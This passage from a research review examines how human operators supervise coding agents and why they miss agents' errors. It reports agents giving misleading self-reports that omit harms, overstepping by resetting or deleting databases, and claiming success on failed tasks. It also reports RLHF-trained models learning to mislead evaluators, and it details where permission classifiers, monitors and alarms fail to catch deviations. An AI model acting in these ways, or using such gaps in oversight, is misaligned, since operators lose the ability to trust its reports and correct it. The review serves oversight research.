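Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the misses came from doing nothing. They most often failed because their checks didn't produce evidence of the defect. They produced such evidence in 35 cases, recognised the defect in 30 of them and fixed it in 26, about three-quarters of the 35. They caught two more defects by other routes, at least one of them by reading the code.

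### Checks that can't expose the fault

In 34 of the 43 misses, none of the participant's checks could have revealed the defect. One participant ran the tests and the required checks and reported, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." Others asked the agent to check its own code or to handle unspecified edge cases. Such requests leave the agent to decide what might be wrong, even though they feel like verification.

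The agent may have misunderstood the task from the start. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 50 real bug fixes, with five attempts per model at each. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run, but only 44% passed the project's tests. An operator who judged runs by whether the agent had finished would have counted every one as a success. Rerunning the agent and comparing its answers wouldn't have helped much either, since all five attempts failed on 19 of the 50 tasks.

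Mehta attributes such failures to the agent repeating the same misreading, because its wrong fixes for a task resembled each other far more than fixes for unrelated tasks did. That comparison is biased toward this explanation, since any two fixes for the same bug tend to change the same code. The failure rates are also out of date, because the models are from 2025 and early 2026. But the failures are consistent enough that a second opinion from the same agent is weak evidence.

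Mehta also found that silent failures were slightly more common in shorter runs. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated an unusually long run as a warning sign, a check that would miss an agent that quickly settles on the wrong interpretation. The link between short runs and silent failures may mostly reflect differences between models, though. GPT-5 averaged about 10 steps and failed silently on many tasks, while Gemini averaged 78 steps and failed silently on only four tasks.

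People also tend to check whatever is easiest to check. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) observed four software engineers, with less than a year to more than ten years of experience, using the coding agent Cline. The agent had to write a script to find an Excel file with a particular sheet and copy data from it into a new workbook.

All four engineers took an active part in planning the task, and three read the agent's plan closely. While the agent worked, two looked away from the laptop. One said of the results, "I'm not reading all of that." Afterwards, the engineers mostly judged the Excel file rather than the code that produced it. None could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did.

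Four people are too few to establish a rate, and counting functions is a poor test of supervision. The engineers received the correct workbook they had asked for, and the engineer who saw inconsistencies in the output had the agent fix them. The study does describe when attention fell. Catalan and colleagues suspect that it fell because there was so much text on the screen. If so, a more complete live display could lead people to read less of it.

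In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants' checks improved with practice. After their first three tasks, participants learned which of their functions had been wrong. The share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though they made extra checks just as often. More of their checks tested the right thing, and they recognised more of what the checks revealed. Their confidence barely changed. Some of the gain may be specific to the laboratory, since one participant said the first results had suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

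### Evidence that people misread

In five of the misses, the participant had the evidence on screen but didn't recognise it. In the billing task, this would mean running a charge and an equal refund, seeing $50 and moving on.

An agent can also write a wrong check, so the operator has to judge the check too. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false. The researchers showed 86 programmers short Python functions with assertions written by older GPT models and asked whether each assertion described the function correctly.

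Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49% of the incorrect ones. One function returned the elements that two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the incorrect assertion gave it as [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion recognised the error.

Treating an incorrect assertion as the thing to flag gives a hit rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%, so

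d′ = z(49%) − z(26%) = −0.03 + 0.64 = 0.61

c = −(−0.03 − 0.64) ÷ 2 = 0.34

The participants tended to accept assertions, but their main problem was difficulty telling good ones from bad. An operator who became more suspicious without getting better at telling them apart would catch more bad assertions but also reject many more good ones.

As in *Looks Fine to Me*, confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether people were right or wrong. People who recognised an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 97. But Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experience or Python expertise helped, whereas skill did seem to help with silent defects. Skilled programmers may be better at thinking of a test that exposes a defect than at spotting a logical error by eye, which could explain the difference. The difference could also be due to chance, because the skill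 groups in *Looks Fine to Me* were so small.

### Trust in the agent's account

An agent usually explains its work, and the explanation can make wrong work look right. In the assertion experiment, some comments described the assertion accurately and others left out part of what it required. People judged 54% of assertions correctly with an incomplete comment and 63% with none, though this difference may be due to chance. There is stronger statistical evidence that people did worse with incomplete comments than with accurate ones. Incomplete comments also raised average confidence, from 3.99 with no comment to 4.25. Similarly, a better trace display made people surer of wrong answers in the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

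Even with accurate comments, people judged the assertions no better than they did with none. This matters for agents' self-reports, which leave out most of what the agent did. An operator may feel better informed after reading one but be no better at recognising an error.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who couldn't check the answer themselves. High school graduates judged a model's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the published accuracy figures:

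| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw. That finding is more solid than the study's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, which the data support only partly. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2, so it seems to have given people some useful information. Acceptance of wrong answers was highest with the one-sided argument, but with 25 people in each group, a difference of five points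 could easily be chance.

Operators can usually run the code, which puts them in a better position than these participants. They lose that advantage if they read the agent's account instead.

### Models trained on human approval

Training might also make models better at getting people to accept incorrect work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with an automated substitute for the human raters. If raters can't tell correct work from work that only looks correct, training can reward both.

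*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect in two kinds of task. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before RLHF and 47.9% of those it wrote afterwards, even though they spent slightly longer on each of the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. RLHF hardly improved the model's ability to write correct programs.

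The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a student's tests, while the original model's usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. This follows fairly directly from the reward. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. When they trained models on true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

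The evidence from the other task, answering questions about long stories, has since weakened considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the software cut the stories so short that the model could not have answered 86% to 88% of the questions. The model that scored the answers was not given the stories. Neither model could learn much about correctness, so persuasive writing was the main thing left to reward.

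With the full stories restored and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the sign of misleading behaviour disappeared. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the information to imitate realistic human evaluation.

Chandna and colleagues looked at the programming task less thoroughly. The software had cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read. But the critics didn't retrain that model or repeat any of the tests with people. The jump from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore still a real measurement of one flawed setup, but not an estimate for today's coding agents. The critics accept that optimising for people's approval can create an incentive to mislead them.

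*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some evidence from outside programming. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, up 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased unverified claims and *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead. The self-report in the invoice session has the same form. Every statement in it is true, but it omits the deleted customers. This similarity alone doesn't show that training caused the omission.

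### Activity and real scrutiny

If operators can't tell from their own confidence that they are missing something, software might try to detect it from their behaviour. *Looks Fine to Me* recorded keystrokes, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate, but found few useful signs.

Participants typed and moved the cursor at much the same rate whether they caught a silent defect or missed it, but they paused more when they caught it. They spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it. This makes sense because someone who reruns the supplied example produces plenty of activity, while someone who is comparing the code with the requirements may sit still. But the pauses are useful evidence only because participants had little else to do. In an ordinary office, an operator who stops typing may be reading the code or taking a break.

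Eye movements gave contradictory results. Across all participants, catches were associated with fewer *fixations* (moments when the eyes rest on one place) per minute than misses. But the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed another made more fixations per minute when they caught the defect. Heart rate and breathing, recorded by a watch, didn't differ between catches and misses. They mostly showed people growing calmer as the session went on.

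Reviewers can look at code for longer without inspecting it more closely. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, stayed about the same.

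Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers found the faults planted in the files, so the extra time may have been useful. They cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at the faulty code itself found more bugs. A warning system based on that finding would be hard to build, because the software would have to know where the bug was.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. The 16 people who caught the defect in one task and missed it in the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the task where they caught it. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding a defect probably makes people feel that they checked thoroughly.

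### After a visible failure

A visible failure may make people more wary of the agent on the next task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure. When a correct task came in between, they caught 1 of 11 (9%). The researchers suggest that the failure briefly restored people's scrutiny and that one success was enough to undo it.

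The sample is too small to rely on. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and one more catch would have doubled their rate. The idea that extra scrutiny simply faded after a success also fits the data poorly. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects in tasks that came before any visible failure in the same round, so the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. The correct task may have made people unusually trusting, or these six people may have been weaker at the task, or tired because their silent defect always came last in a round.

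Overall, a visible failure earlier in the round barely changed the catch rate. A lasting increase would be valuable because coding agents often fail visibly, for instance when a test breaks. But they usually fix the failure themselves, and each fix gives the operator another reason to trust the agent.

### What watching the run could change

Watching live output is a poor way to catch an error that no visible check exposes. The `<=` that merged neighbouring classes would be no easier to see while the agent was typing it than in the finished file, and there is usually time to review the code for a defect like this later. Operators watching live could notice that none of the agent's test inputs includes a refund, but they could also see this later in the action log, without the time pressure.

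Watching live output is unlikely to help people who misread evidence and may make the problem worse. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, people took about two minutes to recognise a faulty assertion that stayed in place. An operator following a run would have to recognise such an error while new output kept arriving.

Watching live output could help more when the operator is unsure whether to trust the agent's account, because they would have something to compare it with. The self-report in the invoice session implies that the rounding change fixed the bug. An operator who had seen the test fail again after that edit, and pass only after the reset, would have good reason to doubt it. They could learn the same from the log afterwards, but a report of success gives them little reason to open it.

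## Arrangements that help operators catch deviations in time

An operator watching live output can fail at any of five steps, from seeing the deviation on the screen to stopping the agent before it does damage. Most arrangements help with one or two of these steps, and some do not rely on the operator at all. They take time and money, and several also leave the operator knowing less about the work.

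### Approving a plan instead of each command

A plan lets the operator make one large decision before the agent edits anything. The agent waits for the answer, so the operator doesn't have to spot a deviation as the output scrolls past. Operators also seem more willing to object to a plan. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, and suggests that they scrutinise plans more closely.

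Operators may well scrutinize plans more closely than commands, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. If a plan makes 16 separate decisions and the operator has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the same as for a command, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%. The gap in rejection rates could therefore arise without any extra scrutiny. The option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for ordinary refinements. Rejection is also less common elsewhere. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites a deployment of another coding agent in which engineers approved 82% of plans.

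Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or clicked through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the change later or expected to inspect the result. One had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The same habit makes permission prompts fail, and asking operators to approve a whole plan instead doesn't necessarily break it.

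The researchers then built a tool, also called Waypoint, that shows the evidence for each assumption in a plan and lets the developer comment on individual parts. Sixteen developers planned one feature with it and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They asked for tests or evidence 20 times with Waypoint and 6 times with plan mode, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times with Waypoint and 7 times with plan mode. Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 with plan mode. Participants were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan alone, although they did no better on a comprehension quiz. The researchers didn't plant mistakes in the plans, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped developers catch more mistakes.

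Even a careful operator can't tell from a plan what the agent will do if the plan fails. In the invoice session, the plan would have been to find the rounding error, fix it and run the tests, and the operator would have been right to approve it. The agent turned to the reset script only after its edit failed.

Agents also drop parts of their plans. When Felder and colleagues had agents implement the accepted plans, the agents followed 31 of 33 commitments that developers had added through Waypoint, but only 11 of 18 from ordinary plan mode. One agent finished the server side and left out the planned web and mobile changes, but still passed every test of the required behaviour. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* that three open models carried out all their declared steps in order in only 12% to 25% of runs on real software bugs. This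 standard is strict, since an agent may have good reasons to change its plan, but it ignores extra actions, so an agent that followed its plan and also reset the database would pass.

Reminding the agent of its plan helps somewhat. Across 21,120 runs, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results. The plans were generic bug-fixing routines and the models were small or old by current standards, so the effect could differ for a detailed plan that an operator has approved.

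Approving a plan can also reduce the oversight that follows. In Claude Code, the first approval option normally also starts auto mode, so one keypress accepts the plan and leaves later commands to the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, pressing Shift+Tab, the shortcut for switching modes, while a plan is waiting also approves it.

### Checks that block the action

An automated check, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, can watch for deviations in the operator's place and block them before the command runs. Auto mode first allows calls that can't change anything, such as file reads, and commands covered by narrow allow-rules. It ignores broad allow-rules, such as the one for `python`. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the operator can review them through version control. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests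 and launching a subagent, goes to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, then reconsiders only the calls it flagged, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and 52 real overeager actions:

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
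| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage greatly reduces interruptions but lets more deviations through. The classifier gets better at separating deviations from acceptable actions (d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6), but it also requires stronger evidence to flag an action (the criterion rises from −0.07 to 0.85).

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if it is a scripted run with nobody to ask. If false blocks occur independently in 0.4% of calls, an agent would need about 5,000 harmless calls to reach twenty, so an operator who sees prompts again has reason to take them seriously. Real false blocks probably come in clusters, though, when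 an agent keeps retrying the same harmless command. A destructive command that the classifier allows does not trigger the return to manual approval.

OpenAI's Auto-review similarly tells an agent to find a safer path after a refusal or stop and ask the user.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on less obvious cases. Agents performed 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches, and the benchmark defined which objects they were allowed to change. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the actions outside those limits, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. Claude Code's checker also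 blocked 37% of the authorised actions, so its d′ was only 0.24.

The checkers performed very poorly, but for 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor any tool output stated the limit that the action crossed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. An operator who meant "my files" would have known not to approve this, so unstated limits are one of the few areas where a person has a clear advantage over an automated check.

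Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which objects the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with these sentences, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. Stating the limits takes the operator a few seconds and is probably the easiest remedy available. It won't work as well everywhere, because the researchers took the sentences from the rules they used for grading, while operators may not think of the relevant limit in advance. Agents also breach limits that operators have stated, as in the invoice session, and such breaches were the most common complaint in the logs that Tang and colleagues studied.

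### Corrections while the agent works

Meta uses a system called Wink to catch problems that build up over several steps. Wink rereads the session at intervals, using a second model to search for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, repetitive loops and repeated tool failures (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Wink*). If the model finds one, Wink adds a correction to the agent's context. The agent keeps working during the check, and the developer doesn't see the correction.

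The researchers found at least one of these problems in 29% of nearly 43,000 production sessions. Agents ignored instructions in 16% and made unrequested changes in 6.6%. Of the sessions corrected once, 90.9% recovered, as did 79.1% of those corrected several times. For ignored instructions and unrequested changes, the recovery rates were 87.8% and 78.5%.

A model judged the recoveries by reading the next 15 steps, with no uncorrected group for comparison. Some agents would have recovered anyway, and Nanda and colleagues saw cases where a correction arrived after the agent had already corrected itself. A separate comparison on live traffic gives a better estimate of the benefit. Wink found a problem in 15.1% of its checks with corrections switched on, compared with 18.6% when it only observed, a reduction of about a fifth. In a 15-day randomised test, developers stepped in 4.2% less often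 per session.

These effects are modest, but they require no effort from the developer. Wink's checks can also miss the moment when a correction would help. If it checked the invoice session every five calls, as it did in the live comparison, its first check would come before the reset and find nothing wrong, and the next would come too late. Agents can also ignore the correction, which accounted for 37% of a sample of failed recoveries. Because the developer sees neither the problem nor the correction, they may not know to look more closely at what the agent had already changed.

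### Alarms that say when to look

An alarm gets the operator to look sooner but leaves the decision to them. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an alarm on an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent fully completed 290 of 361 tasks. It ended by claiming success in 64 of the 71 failures and reported failure in none, so an operator could not have relied on it to report a problem.

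CURA runs outside the agent and reads only telemetry: its screenshots, actions, timing, amount of output and reasoning text. It makes no calls to a language model. Instead, it gives each step a risk score *S*, which rises when the agent writes phrases such as "going in circles" or the screen changes in an unexpected way. It then keeps a running total

*W* = max(0, previous *W* + *S* − 0.5)

and raises the alarm when *W* reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 17, a series of steps that each score 1.5 would trigger it on the seventeenth step. Ordinary steps score lower and let the total sink back towards zero. The researchers set the threshold using successful runs, so that they could be 95% confident that false alarms would stay below a chosen limit:

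| Limit on false alarms | Actual false alarm rate | Failures detected | Median warning before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

At the middle setting, the alarm would catch about 30 of the 71 failures and go off in 19 successful runs. That is a good ratio, but it depends on how often tasks fail, and here one in five did. If only one in a hundred failed, an operator would get about 15 false alarms for every real one and would presumably learn to ignore the alarm.

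CURA mostly detects runs in which the agent struggles for a long time. It caught none of the failures on media-player and document tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently. An alarm for unusually long runs caught 34% of failures at the middle setting, compared with 41% for CURA in a stricter test. So the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed were using a decent rule when they treated a long run as a bad sign. But neither method would catch a single quick command that deletes a database, especially in a session that otherwise goes well.

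Kumar and colleagues reran 70 failed tasks with a stronger model, rather than a person, responding to the alarms. The alarm went off in 38 reruns, and 23 tasks succeeded, though some may have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. A person would need time to understand what the agent was doing before they could help, and the experiments with traces suggest that this is hard. The alarm also relies partly on the agent's reasoning, and a developer could inadvertently train an agent to leave warning signs out of it.

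### Asking at the right moments

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers about when they wanted an agent to consult them. Eleven chose key milestones, and only two wanted to be consulted solely when something risky or unexpected happened. Auto mode works in almost the opposite way, contacting the operator after repeated trouble. Shukla and colleagues also note that 81% of the 48 people in Zhou and colleagues' checkpoint experiment preferred intermediate checks.

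Milestones help operators catch drift because they can compare the work so far with the request before the agent continues. They do little to prevent the database reset, which could happen between two milestones. Twelve of the engineers worried about losing their understanding of their own code, so they may want regular check-ins as much to keep up with the work as to catch mistakes.

Hedwig is a coding agent that uses the developer's past approvals, refusals and corrections to learn when to ask before acting. It first enforces fixed rules, such as a ban on editing certain files. A small statistical model then scores the proposed action by features such as its size, its type and how often the developer refused similar ones. In the researchers' demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran with a line in the output for later inspection, and those below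 0.20 waited for the developer's answer.

The evidence so far comes from two small tasks with simulated developers. For a cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a judging model rated worth checking, and about two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in an instruction file, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

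A more serious problem with learning from approvals is that the system could learn to stop asking developers who click "yes" out of habit. In this test, Hedwig inferred that a developer wanted fewer check-ins if they had approved at least 90% of past actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so nearly all of them might qualify, including those who never read the prompts. Hedwig also takes into account how carefully a developer reviews changes, which could help, but Shukla and colleagues haven't tested it with real users.

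### Giving a slow operator more time

All these remedies are meant to speed up or replace the operator. Lengthening the harm window can also satisfy the timing condition, and it doesn't require anyone to spot the command as it runs. Suppose the operator in the invoice session had copied the database file to another disk that morning. The reset would still take less than two seconds, but the operator could restore the sample customers for as long as the copy existed.

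Zhong and colleagues' reports of file misuse suggest that a way to restore files would often help, since most users noticed the harm immediately and many still lost files permanently.

Delayed deletion also gives operators more time to catch a deviation. At PocketOS, an operator who glanced at the terminal every five minutes would almost certainly have looked too late. With Railway's 48-hour delay, even someone who checked once a day would look twice before the deletion became final. They would still have to recognise what they saw, but a missing production database soon becomes obvious, usually because customers report problems.

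Staged changes keep the agent's mistakes away from anything that matters. The agent can edit a separate branch or try a migration on a copy of the database, and the harm window stays open until the operator merges the branch or runs the migration for real. This takes little work for source code, but much more when it requires copying a large database or imitating the outside services a program depends on.

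A sandbox limits which harms the agent can cause. By default, OpenAI runs Codex without network access, so it can't send a secret to an outside server. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it, such as an invoice database in the project folder.

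Backups also have to be out of the agent's reach, unlike those at PocketOS, which were on the deleted volume. A backup can't bring back a secret that has left the machine, and it helps with a silent defect only if someone eventually discovers it. For ordinary destructive commands, though, a protected copy helps more than any realistic improvement in reaction time. Hedwig doesn't yet consider reversibility when deciding whether to ask, which seems a significant omission.

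### Whether operators use the attention they save

The usual objection to automating oversight is that people get worse at what they no longer do. Bainbridge made this argument about industrial plants. Experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues support it with respect to attention, since people with other tasks missed more failures when the automation was consistently reliable. Supporters of automated checks reply that operators were already reading few of the prompts, and that fewer interruptions leave them fresher for the cases that need a person.

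Both arguments can be right, depending on what the operator still has to look at. Suppose 3 in 1,000 tool calls are deviations, and a check catches 83% of them while flagging 0.4% of harmless calls. If the check refers everything it flags to the operator, about 38% of the prompts will concern real deviations. Deviations are then no longer rare among the prompts, and the operator has good reason to read each one. But only about one in 2,000 of the calls the check lets through is a deviation, so an operator watching the terminal for those has a target about six times rarer than before.

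The evidence that people use the saved attention well is thin. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts piled up, so asking less often should avoid some of that decline. But in Yan's experiment, people still approved nearly half of the overreach when a model spared them many of the harmless prompts. Some of the saved time also goes into producing more. Among Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests, and each of those is something else to review. (They may have been more productive developers to begin with.)

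There is even less evidence on whether coding agents' operators lose skill. Twelve of Hedwig's 21 respondents feared losing their understanding of the code, but that doesn't show that any of them did. No study here has followed the same operators over months of automated approval and then tested whether they had become worse at recognising a bad command.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and it warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". An operator can follow this advice in Claude Code by adding an ask-rule, which triggers a permission prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode. These prompts would be few, and each would concern a command the operator had already marked as important.

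It is hard to know in advance which tasks are high-stakes. The agent at PocketOS was doing routine work in a staging environment when it deleted the production data, so its operator could have followed Anthropic's advice and still seen no reason to review that session.
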